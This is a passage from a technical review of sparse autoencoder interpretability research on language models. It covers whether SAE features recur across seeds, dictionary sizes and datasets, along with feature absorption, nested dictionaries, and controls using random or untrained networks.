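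A researcher who wants to explain most of what the reconstruction contributes can therefore rely mainly on features that recur. The test is weaker evidence about whether GPT-2 uses those features as units, because deleting any direction that carries a lot of the activation will harm prediction, even a "giraffe" direction that really combines fifty attributes. An unstable feature with a small average effect can still matter on the few tokens where it is active.

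More training did not remove the instability. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The choice of architecture made a larger difference:

| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
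| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

The L1 design reconstructs activations less well at a similar L0, which Gerasimov and colleagues describe as a trade-off. But the L1 design is still more stable when explained variance is nearly the same, as in the second and third rows. One possible reason is that an L1 penalty can favor one of several descriptions that a fixed limit on active features scores the same. The runs would then agree even if the description they share is wrong. For example, an L1 penalty should favor the "red triangle" direction in every run, whether or not the network uses it.

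The loss alone can't explain all the agreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features was far lower across a wide range of cut-offs. The architecture, training text and SAE settings were the same, so the trained model's recurring features depend on something it learned.

### Different features in the same space

A feature can also fail to reappear because another run describes the same region of activation space with different directions. Suppose run 1 learns a direction d. Run 2 learns three new directions at right angles to one another, with d lying equally between them. Measured along the new axes, d is

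(0.577, 0.577, 0.577)

since 3 × 0.577² = 1. Its cosine similarity with each new axis is 0.577, so it fails the 0.7 cut-off and counts as missing, although run 2 can reproduce anything that run 1 writes along d. Between two axes the similarity would be 0.707, which just passes. Between n axes it is 1/√n, or only 0.32 for ten.

The two descriptions aren't equally sparse, because run 2 needs three active features where run 1 needs one. If many activations lay exactly along d, training should favour a dictionary that includes d. This kind of ambiguity therefore arises only if the data has no strongly preferred axes or training stops at a worse solution.

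Gerasimov and colleagues built a small artificial dataset to show that such a region is enough to cause instability. It had 32 dimensions and 100 true directions. Eighty were in general position, while the other twenty all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first eighty almost perfectly in every run, but features for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This agrees with the uniqueness theorems, because twenty directions in one plane violate the spark condition.

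In GPT-2, they tested whether the unstable features of one run occupy the same region as those of another. They took the main axes of variation among the unstable directions in one SAE and found that these axes described the unstable directions in the other SAEs nearly as well as those in the first. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked about as well on other runs.

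So the unstable features are not random noise, but the region they share is very large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, unstable features span about 59–65% of the dimensions of the activation space, compared with about 80% for stable features. A random subspace containing 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of a typical direction's squared length. Showing that two runs place their unstable features in the same broad region does not show that a particular group in one run translates into a particular group in the next. Only such a translation would let a researcher treat the two dictionaries as versions of one description. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable feature comes from this ambiguity.

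### Weekdays, years and other curved concepts

Some concepts may have no preferred axes because they have more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a multidimensional feature is more than a collection of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that are never active together, as dog breeds might be. Otherwise, they call it irreducible.

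A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other and aren't nonzero only one at a time. On a circle of radius 1, a point with a horizontal coordinate of 0.6 must have a vertical coordinate of 0.8 or −0.8, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence. Both coordinates are nonzero at almost every point on the circle.

An SAE could represent a circle with a few fixed axes, but most points would then need several active features. Engels and colleagues argue that sparsity pressure makes it learn many directions around the circle instead. They searched for groups of similar directions in existing dictionaries and found circles for days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

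In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to curved shapes in general, which they call manifolds. An SAE can capture such a shape with a small group of features that are all active everywhere on it, or it can tile the shape with features that each cover a part. Many different sets of features can do either equally well, so Bhalla and colleagues regard disagreement between seeds as a natural result of the geometry.

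In Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs of five architectures used neither method cleanly. They needed many more features to reconstruct a concept than the concept had dimensions, and the features overlapped. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some features that were active for years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Anyone reading the label of only one such feature would miss the sequence of years it belongs to. The experiment varied the architecture, dictionary size and L0 but not the seed, so it does not measure how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from curved concepts.

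A simple calculation suggests that this explanation does not work for a finely tiled circle. Suppose two runs each cover a circle with evenly spaced features, and the second set is rotated by half the spacing. With three features per run, neighbouring directions from the two runs are 60 degrees apart. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, so no features match at a cut-off of 0.7. With eight features per run, the angle falls to 22.5 degrees and the similarity rises to 0.92, so every feature has a match and the features would look stable. The explanation is more convincing for coarse tilings and for shapes with more dimensions, where features can be further apart.

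Weekdays may also be a poor example of a continuous shape. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday circle in equal steps, starting from an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. If positions between two days stood for times of day, the words "early" and "late" should move the activation towards the neighbouring days. Clock times moved it in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

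Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the weekdays as seven separate states arranged in a circle. If they are right, one feature per day is a natural description, and different training runs are more likely to arrive at it. The ambiguity that Bhalla and colleagues describe would then have to come from continuous concepts, and finding a circle is not enough to show that a concept is continuous.

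### Changing the training data

Researchers also choose how much data an SAE sees. In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to count shared features. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

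| Activations | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

With 25 million activations, reconstruction quality was already close to the reference's. Scores on several other standard tests hardly depended on the amount of data, or rose and fell without a clear trend. A researcher who looked only at these scores might stop at 25 million activations, even though the BatchTopK dictionary trained on that amount shared one feature in six with the larger run.

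Even at 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that features have recognisable counterparts before their directions closely align. This interpretation calls for caution, because one of their moderately aligned pairs matches a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

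Both runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with different seeds. If so, matched features could agree just because they began as the same feature. A similar problem affects an earlier study that matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection it used had the same random seed, and they think the study's positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

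Ghosh and colleagues also prove that as a dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it learns a dictionary that approaches the one learned from the full dataset. The proof assumes that all solutions that minimize the loss contain the same features and that training finds one of these solutions. The experiments with different seeds call both assumptions into question, so the theorem can't resolve the dispute.

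The results also depend on which activations a researcher selects. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations that were as far apart as possible, the automated labels scored higher than with random selection in 79% of comparisons, but the reconstructions were worse. The selected activations were also unusually large. Selecting activations this way could make a dictionary look more interpretable while making it less representative of what the model usually does.

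The kind of text can also matter, as Dorrell's results on French and computer code suggested. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Cho and colleagues (2025) argue that outside text may be partly unfamiliar to the model, and report that SAEs agree better across seeds when they are trained on text the model wrote. This could mean that familiar text reveals the model's features more clearly, or that generated text is less varied and leaves fewer patterns on which the runs can differ. Testing both sets of SAEs on the same human-written text would help separate these explanations.

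### Agreement between language models

If SAEs trained on two language models learned the same features, those features could not be peculiar to one network. Comparing SAEs across models is harder than comparing them across seeds, because a direction in one model's activation space has no direct meaning in the other's.

As Ghosh and colleagues report, Lan and colleagues (2024) found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar across language models. This result is weaker than a match between individual features, and it resembles what Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable features.

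Language models also learn from similar text, and researchers usually analyse them with the same few SAE designs. SAEs could therefore find a "giraffe" feature in two models even if neither model computes with it. By Wimsatt's standard, agreement would be more convincing if it held across different methods of analysis as well as different models.

### Making dictionaries agree

Several methods make SAEs more consistent by restricting what they can learn. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues (2025) developed for vision models, tie each direction to typical points in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text activations but could not get competitive reconstructions. They also changed the reconstruction error to give more weight to directions with little variation. This reduced the number of unstable features but made the ordinary reconstruction substantially worse.

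Another approach penalises large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added such a penalty to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The share of live features that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. The success rate of steering rose from 6% to 13%, although only 185 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE had usable labels and could be tested.

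The penalty also left most of the dictionary's features dead. In the steering experiment, the ordinary SAE had 16,384 live features and the penalised one had 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might learn much the same ones, but they did not train one to check. These SAEs were also unusually unstable without the penalty. They shared under 2% of their features, whereas Paulo and Belrose found 42% with the same rule on another Pythia model.

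In pooling, by contrast, the runs stay independent until training is over. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary built from the features that had reappeared least often did worse than an SAE given the same brief training from random weights.

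Even so, the further training changed some of the pooled features into less reproducible ones. Gerasimov and colleagues take this to suggest that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction. If so, a researcher who discards every unstable feature gets a more consistent dictionary but may lose some of the information in the activations.

Whether agreement is evidence of discovery depends on how the researcher obtained it. A researcher can get perfect agreement by using the same seed twice or by fixing the dictionary before training. Some methods come close to rewarding agreement directly. For example, mutual feature regularisation, which Jedryszek and Crook describe, trains several SAEs side by side and encourages them to learn similar features. If the SAEs then learn similar features, this mainly confirms that the training worked. Pooling provides better evidence because each feature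 had already reappeared in runs that did not influence one another, although those runs still shared their data and loss.

Researchers could test whether a stabilising method finds features in the model or merely makes the runs agree. They could apply it to artificial data with known directions and check whether the runs agree on the correct ones. They could also apply it to an untrained network, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with ordinary SAEs. If the runs agreed just as well there, the method itself would be producing the agreement.

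## Changing the size of the dictionary

Dictionary size, unlike the random seed, is a setting of the method, and nobody knows its right value. If the model has a definite list of features, a larger dictionary should at least keep the features of a smaller one and add rarer ones. It should replace them if the features that appear depend on the dictionary's size.

In early results, larger dictionaries both divided existing features more finely and added features for new information. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three features in its place, for letters, for digits and for base64 that encodes plain text. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained dictionaries of several sizes on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A larger one had features for individual chemical elements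 that a smaller one lacked. These examples didn't show how much of a dictionary's growth was finer division and how much was new information.

### Moving features between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed two methods to test whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, by which they mean one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it divides into smaller ones). One method, stitching, tests completeness by moving features from a large SAE into a small one.

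Stitching is possible because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum, so a researcher can add one feature's contribution to another SAE's output or take it away. The procedure has three steps:

1. Add one feature from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. The error falls if the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. It rises if the smaller SAE already had a similar feature, because both now write the same thing.
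2. Use these results to choose a cut-off for cosine similarity. A feature is "novel" if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE is below the cut-off. Otherwise, it is a replacement for something the smaller SAE already had.
3. Add the novel features, then swap in the replacements. One replacement may resemble several old features, so link every pair above the cut-off and swap each linked group as a whole.

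Adding a redundant feature makes the reconstruction worse because it duplicates what the small SAE already contributes. Suppose an activation has a value of 1 along some direction and the small SAE reconstructs it as 0.9, for a squared error of 0.01. If the added feature also contributes 0.9, the total is 1.8 and the squared error rises to 0.64.

Leask and colleagues applied this to eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. When they compared the two smallest, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE were novel at a similarity cut-off of 0.7. Adding them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One novel feature was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Two SAEs of the same size, by contrast, had counterparts for 94% of each other's features, so retraining alone doesn't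 explain why so many features were novel.

The other 879 features were replacements. Swapping them in almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE described much the same information with fewer active features. It is less clear whether the swaps also improved reconstruction, because the paper's main text reports an average improvement but a caption in its appendix describes a general increase in error.

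Stitching therefore shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. Someone who believes in a definite list of features would expect this, since a dictionary with 768 entries can't hold thousands of features. The result is evidence only against the idea that a particular dictionary already contains every feature. Leask and colleagues also did not test dictionaries as large as the ones for Claude.

The cut-off can also misclassify features. A feature that combines three perpendicular features of the smaller SAE in equal parts has a similarity below 0.7 to each of them, as the previous section's example showed, so the rule counts it as novel although it adds no information. The best cut-off also varies between models. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the value that best separated helpful features from harmful ones was about 0.4.

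### Taking a feature apart

Some replacements resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once. Splitting doesn't explain this, because it turns one feature into many. Leask and colleagues suspected that the cause was composition, the "red triangle" effect.

Training a second SAE on the directions of the first can test whether those directions are combinations of others. One such meta-SAE learned to reconstruct the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary as sums of directions from a list of 2,304, using an average of four for each.

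The parts often made sense. The "Einstein" direction contained parts for science and scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. "Rugby" had parts for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they described. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The other four features were chosen at random, so a rough idea of the topic was often enough to pick the right one.

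The parts also resembled features that smaller SAEs had learned directly from GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with the most similar feature from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse. Many features in a large dictionary are therefore roughly sums of features from a small one, which is strong evidence that they aren't atomic in Leask and colleagues' sense.

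Splitting features into parts doesn't show that they are unreal. The meta-SAE reproduced only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so the parts left out much of the typical feature. The "Einstein" feature may well contain something that no list of general properties captures, since a famous German scientist whose name starts with E could be someone else. The parts also depend on settings, as the features do. A meta-SAE with a larger dictionary, or with eight parts for each direction, might have divided "Einstein" differently.

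Storing Einstein as a sum could be useful to a model. If the activation for his name points partly along "German", a later layer can use his nationality without a special rule for Einstein. Other layers might still respond to the whole combination, for example to retrieve the theory of relativity. "Einstein" would then be a unit of the computation made of smaller parts, like a water molecule. If no layer responds to the combination, "Einstein" is only an economical description, like "giraffe". A meta-SAE can't distinguish these cases because it is trained only on the features' directions, not on the inputs that activate the features or the layers that use them.

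Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. They found no size that was best on all their tests. When they used a single feature to detect a known property of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of a review, the effect of dictionary size varied between datasets. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse on a test of whether removing one concept leaves the others intact, though not every increase in size worsened the result.

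### Measuring absorption with first letters

Feature absorption would produce the parts for "words starting with a capital E" and "words starting with R". If the general feature for a first letter doesn't activate on a word, the word's own feature has to encode that letter.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues identified and named this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They first produced it in a toy dataset with four perpendicular directions. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. The researchers then made a single change, allowing direction 1 to occur only with direction 0. The feature for direction 0 kept exactly the right direction but no longer activated when direction 1 was present. The feature for direction 1 pointed along the sum of directions 0 and 1, and the other two features were still correct.

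In language models, Chanin and colleagues used spelling because the right answers are known. After a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", the model has to complete "dog has the first letter:". They trained a probe for each letter on the model's activations at the word itself, then looked for matching features in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2.

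One dictionary had a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for variants of "short" was active instead. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

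Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the part of the feature's direction along the S probe, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. Gemma therefore used the "starts with S" direction for "short" as well, so the exception was in the dictionary rather than the model.

To count such cases across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the features for that letter was active. For each word, they estimated the effect of ablating every active feature. A word counted as absorbed if one feature had a much larger effect than all the others and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is

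absorbed words ÷ words that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues measured splitting separately, by adding SAE features to a classifier one at a time. If an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted the letter as split. For example, one dictionary had separate features for "L" and "l". They don't consider this a serious problem, because someone who inspects the dictionary can easily find both features. A gap at "short" is much harder to notice.

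Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 and a smaller set trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. This is direct evidence that dictionary size can distort a feature that the model really has.

The rate is probably too low, because it counts only words on which the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature takes its place. It leaves out words on which the general feature is still active at half strength. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers, because by then the model has moved the information to another token. The thresholds come from manual inspection, but other researchers have adopted the method. *Tree SAE* (2026), for instance, uses the same increase of 0.03 to detect splitting and counts a feature as representing a letter only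 if its F1 score is above 0.4.

First letters may also be unusually prone to absorption. The word "short" always starts with S, and the strength of that information probably varies little between occurrences. A property such as sentiment depends on context, so its rate of absorption could be quite different.

### Nested dictionaries

If a larger dictionary makes general features less reliable because they compete with specific ones, training can protect the general features. Matryoshka SAEs do this by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest.

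Bussmann and colleagues first observed the problem in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature was active on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for both names and a general feature for female words that was active on the names too.

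They then trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B. The smallest nested dictionary had 2,048 features. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Both kinds of SAE were trained on the same activations in the same order, so the difference in absorption comes from the training objective. Someone who had only the BatchTopK dictionary might wrongly conclude that Gemma has no single representation of "starts with S". As in some of the tests with known directions, the better dictionary reconstructed activations less accurately.

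Size also mattered less for Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues trained them with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. Scores on almost all their tests improved or stayed the same as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse.

For first letters, the probes and ablations provide independent evidence that the general feature is in the model. Most other general features in a Matryoshka dictionary lack such evidence, and the nesting would produce a hierarchy whether or not the model has one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or values of L0.

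### Features that persist up to 131,072

Peng and colleagues argue that researchers need neither nesting nor a different dictionary for every task. Their recovery principle implies that, if atoms exist, ordinary SAEs should keep the most common ones at every dictionary size. They tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. With each model, they embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features.

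Peng and colleagues counted a feature as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. For a feature in the dictionary of size 4,096, that meant a match in each of five larger dictionaries. About 73% of the features passed for the Gemini model and 69% for Nemotron. When they compared the inputs that activate the features instead of the features' directions, the figures were 60% and 66%.

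This finding is compatible with Leask and colleagues' because most of a small dictionary can survive even if nearly everything in a large one is new or more specific. Peng and colleagues asked how many features of a small dictionary survive in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues asked how many features of a larger dictionary are new. Of the 4,096 features in the Gemini dictionary, 2,974 persist, which is about 2% of the largest dictionary's size.

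Peng and colleagues also ran two checks on the Gemini SAEs. They retrained three of them with new seeds, and they trained versions of the same three with an L0 of 128:

| Size (L0) | Matched after retraining at the same size | Matched at every larger size | Matched at every larger size, with L0 raised to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | 92% | 59% | 43% |
| 4,096 (32) | 87% | 73% | 59% |
| 32,768 (64) | 54% | 48% | 39% |

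The well-known 70% figure comes from the most favourable of these three sizes. At 32,768, fewer than half of the features persisted, even though they needed a match in only two larger dictionaries. But only 54% matched after retraining at the same size, so most of the loss may come from the general instability of large dictionaries rather than from moving to a larger size.

Peng and colleagues increased L0 along with dictionary size, from 32 for the four smallest dictionaries to 128 for the two largest, and this could have produced the agreement. As a check, the right-hand column gives the results with an L0 of 128 in the smaller dictionary, where 59% of the features at 4,096 still persisted (64% for Nemotron). But the medium-sized dictionaries kept their L0 of 64, so the check doesn't hold L0 constant, and some of the drop may come from comparing dictionaries with different values of L0.

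Matching at 0.7 can also miss absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' toy dataset, the general feature kept a perfect direction but stopped firing on some of its inputs, so it would count as persistent. Comparing activity doesn't fully solve this. For a rare feature that is either on or off, the correlation with a version that fires on only some of the same inputs is roughly the square root of the share it keeps, so it could lose half of them and still reach 0.7.

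The embedding models' results also fell well short of the ideal case. In simulations with real atoms and the correct L0, more than 90% of features persisted by activity, even at a stricter cut-off of 0.8. The embedding models' L0 may have been wrong, the frequencies of their atoms may differ from the simulated ones, or some of their structure may not consist of atoms at all.

### Features shared across datasets

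Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of texts to separate the influence of the model from that of the training texts. One collection contained all the texts. Two came from splitting most of the texts into datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets built from other sources, and two came from splitting the same datasets at random. Any two dictionaries for the same embedding model shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

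As a baseline, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. PCA directions from different collections mostly didn't match, and the highest overlap was 15%. So similar texts don't automatically produce the agreement seen with SAEs.

The PCA baseline is rather easy to beat, however. If two PCA directions account for nearly equal amounts of variation, a small change in the data can rotate both, so they stop matching even though they span the same plane. Retraining an SAE on the same data is a more informative comparison, and it gave 87% agreement for 4,096 features and 54% for 32,768. A dictionary of 16,384 features lies between these two sizes. Compared with retraining on the same data, changing the texts reduces agreement, but a substantial part of the dictionary survives.

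The upper end of the range also needs careful interpretation because many of the collections overlap. The Wikipedia collection and one of the random collections share about 31 million texts. Only the two halves of each division have no texts in common.

Features common in both collections were much more likely to match, as the recovery principle predicts. But a frequent cluster such as "giraffe" would also be more likely to match.

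### General features that disappear and return

Peng and colleagues' boldest prediction is that a general feature will disappear when a growing dictionary splits it, then return once the dictionary has room for both it and the specific features. They tested this on three hierarchies with known answers: the first letters of words, cities with their countries and continents, and the classification of species. For each category, they chose the single feature that detected it best on half of the data and measured its F1 score on the other half. At every level in all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at a dictionary size of 65,536 or 131,072.

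Words beginning with "a" show the predicted disappearance and return most clearly. The table follows the feature closest to "starts with a" in three Gemini dictionaries and gives the share of words on which it was active, by their first two letters:

| Size | L0 | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

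With 2,048 features, the dictionary had separate ones for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each pointed partly in the direction of "a". The same pattern appeared with "short" in Gemma. Peng and colleagues call such mixed directions molecules. In the largest dictionary, the general feature covered nearly all the words again, and the specific features remained.

But L0 changed along with dictionary size. When Peng and colleagues used an L0 of 128 for the smaller dictionaries as well, the general feature no longer disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from an L0 that is too low. The experiment therefore shows that a larger dictionary damages a general feature if the researcher doesn't allow enough active features, and that an adequate L0 can prevent the damage without enlarging the dictionary further.

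Peng and colleagues also searched the largest Gemini dictionary for hierarchies without using known categories. They found about 115,000 pairs of a general and a more specific feature, including a chain from "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns". In each pair, the general feature had to be active on roughly 70% or more of the inputs that activated the specific one. A "food" feature that missed a quarter of all potato texts could still qualify, so these pairs don't rule out absorption.

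### From text embeddings to language models

The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had an L0 between 35 and 44, even though the largest dictionary was 128 times the size of the smallest. If Peng and colleagues are right, keeping L0 this low as the dictionary grows tends to produce composed features, and "Einstein" might have become less of a mixture at a higher L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate that small language models need an L0 of about 200 also suggests that the L0 of these SAEs was too low.

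Results on Gemma are less encouraging. Chanin and colleagues found that a higher L0 reduced absorption but also made first-letter features activate on many words starting with other letters. The cleanest features appeared at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the researchers warn against treating these as the best values because they varied by letter. Bussmann and colleagues found that other designs often got worse as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, even though the scores were averaged over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. The lowest value may account for much of that decline, but general features did not clearly return at the sizes where Peng and colleagues saw them return. A higher L0 also makes TopK dictionaries agree less across seeds, so a researcher may have to give up some stability to get rid of mixtures.

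Embeddings may suit the theory better than the activations inside a language model. An embedding summarises a whole text, and the texts here were mostly questions, answers and encyclopedia passages. Peng and colleagues leave residual streams to future work. A residual stream has a separate activation for every token and carries temporary information for the next layers, such as which word to copy.

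Even in the embeddings, the features an SAE could find depended on how the researchers phrased the input. When they embedded city names alone, no dictionary of any size reliably detected the continent. Detection became reliable only when they embedded a question such as "what continent is Lyon in".

An embedding is also the model's final output, so no later layer uses it. In a language model, researchers can change a feature and see how later layers respond, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short". Even if a feature of an embedding persists at every dictionary size, researchers can't use this test to check whether the model computes with it.

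## Comparison with random dictionaries and untrained networks

An SAE feature can reappear after the SAE is retrained and persist in larger dictionaries without reflecting anything the network learned. Random controls test for this. If a given score is as common for untrained networks as for trained ones, it is not evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned.

However, a tie between a trained network and a random one discredits the score but doesn't show that the two sets of features are equally good. Similarly, a thermometer that shows 20 degrees in every room is useless, but the rooms may still differ in temperature.

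### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They kept the text and the SAE design the same and compared the trained models with four alternatives:

- **Re-randomised.** Random numbers replaced every weight, with the same mean and variance as in the trained weight matrix.
- **Re-randomised except for embeddings.** The vectors that stand for tokens kept their trained values, and random numbers replaced the other weights.
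- **Untrained.** This was the model as it stood before its first training step.
- **Noise input.** The weights were the trained ones, but each token received a new random vector every time it occurred, so "dog" never looked the same twice.

The features were scored with a method called fuzzing. The language model Llama 3.1 70B first labelled 100 features per SAE. It then received passages with certain tokens marked and had to use each feature's label to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens.

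The trained and random networks had similar scores, and the noise-input control scored far from both. Explained variance and other measures of reconstruction showed broadly the same pattern. On some measures, the re-randomised networks resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained network did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the re-randomised weights had the same scale as the trained weights.

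Researchers often test an SAE by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. This standard measure couldn't be used to compare trained and random networks, because a random network predicts text so badly that the replacement hardly affects its predictions.

The noise-input result shows that an SAE and an automated labeller don't produce convincing features from just any activations. The activations must contain some regular pattern from the text, but the network doesn't need to have learned anything from that text.

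Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained networks from random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "dog" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way, so many of their features responded to only one or a few tokens.

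Features from noise input also had high entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is good. But a feature that covers many tokens and still has an accurate description is harder to attribute to the surface of the text. Trained and random networks also differed in the retraining experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, where far fewer features were stable in a GPT-2 with random weights.

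### How an untrained network can have features

A simple argument shows why random weights need not destroy structure in the input. Suppose that the vectors entering a layer are sparse sums of fixed directions:

x = D·z

where z contains the few active values. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

W·x = (W·D)·z.

The directions have changed from D to W·D, but the sparse values z are the same. If the word "dog" has a consistent vector at the input, it also has a consistent vector after a random layer. A feature that an SAE learns for "dog" there reflects a real regularity and is correctly labeled, but the network didn't have to learn that regularity.

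Random networks may also add structure. Heap and colleagues fed sparse artificial data and pure noise to a small network with random weights, then trained SAEs on its inputs and outputs. Among the inputs, the sparse data was much easier to reconstruct with few active features than the noise was. The difference was much smaller among the outputs, which suggests that they were fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or added structure explains more of their results on Pythia.

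*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, the first version of the paper, suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model computes. A later version, under a new title, makes the narrower claim that SAEs may well capture things in trained models that are absent from random ones, but that average label scores fail to detect the difference. The evidence supports the later version better, because the entropy measure did differ between trained and random models.

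### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic tests found poor recovery of known directions, also ran controls on real activations. They kept the language model as it was and prevented parts of the SAE from learning:

- **Frozen Decoder.** The directions that the features write are random and never change. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, trains as usual.
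- **Frozen Encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change. Training can adjust only the threshold at which each feature becomes active and the direction it writes.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The written directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder trains as usual.

The SAEs for layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B have 73,728 features each, and those for layer 16 of Llama 3 8B have 131,072. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

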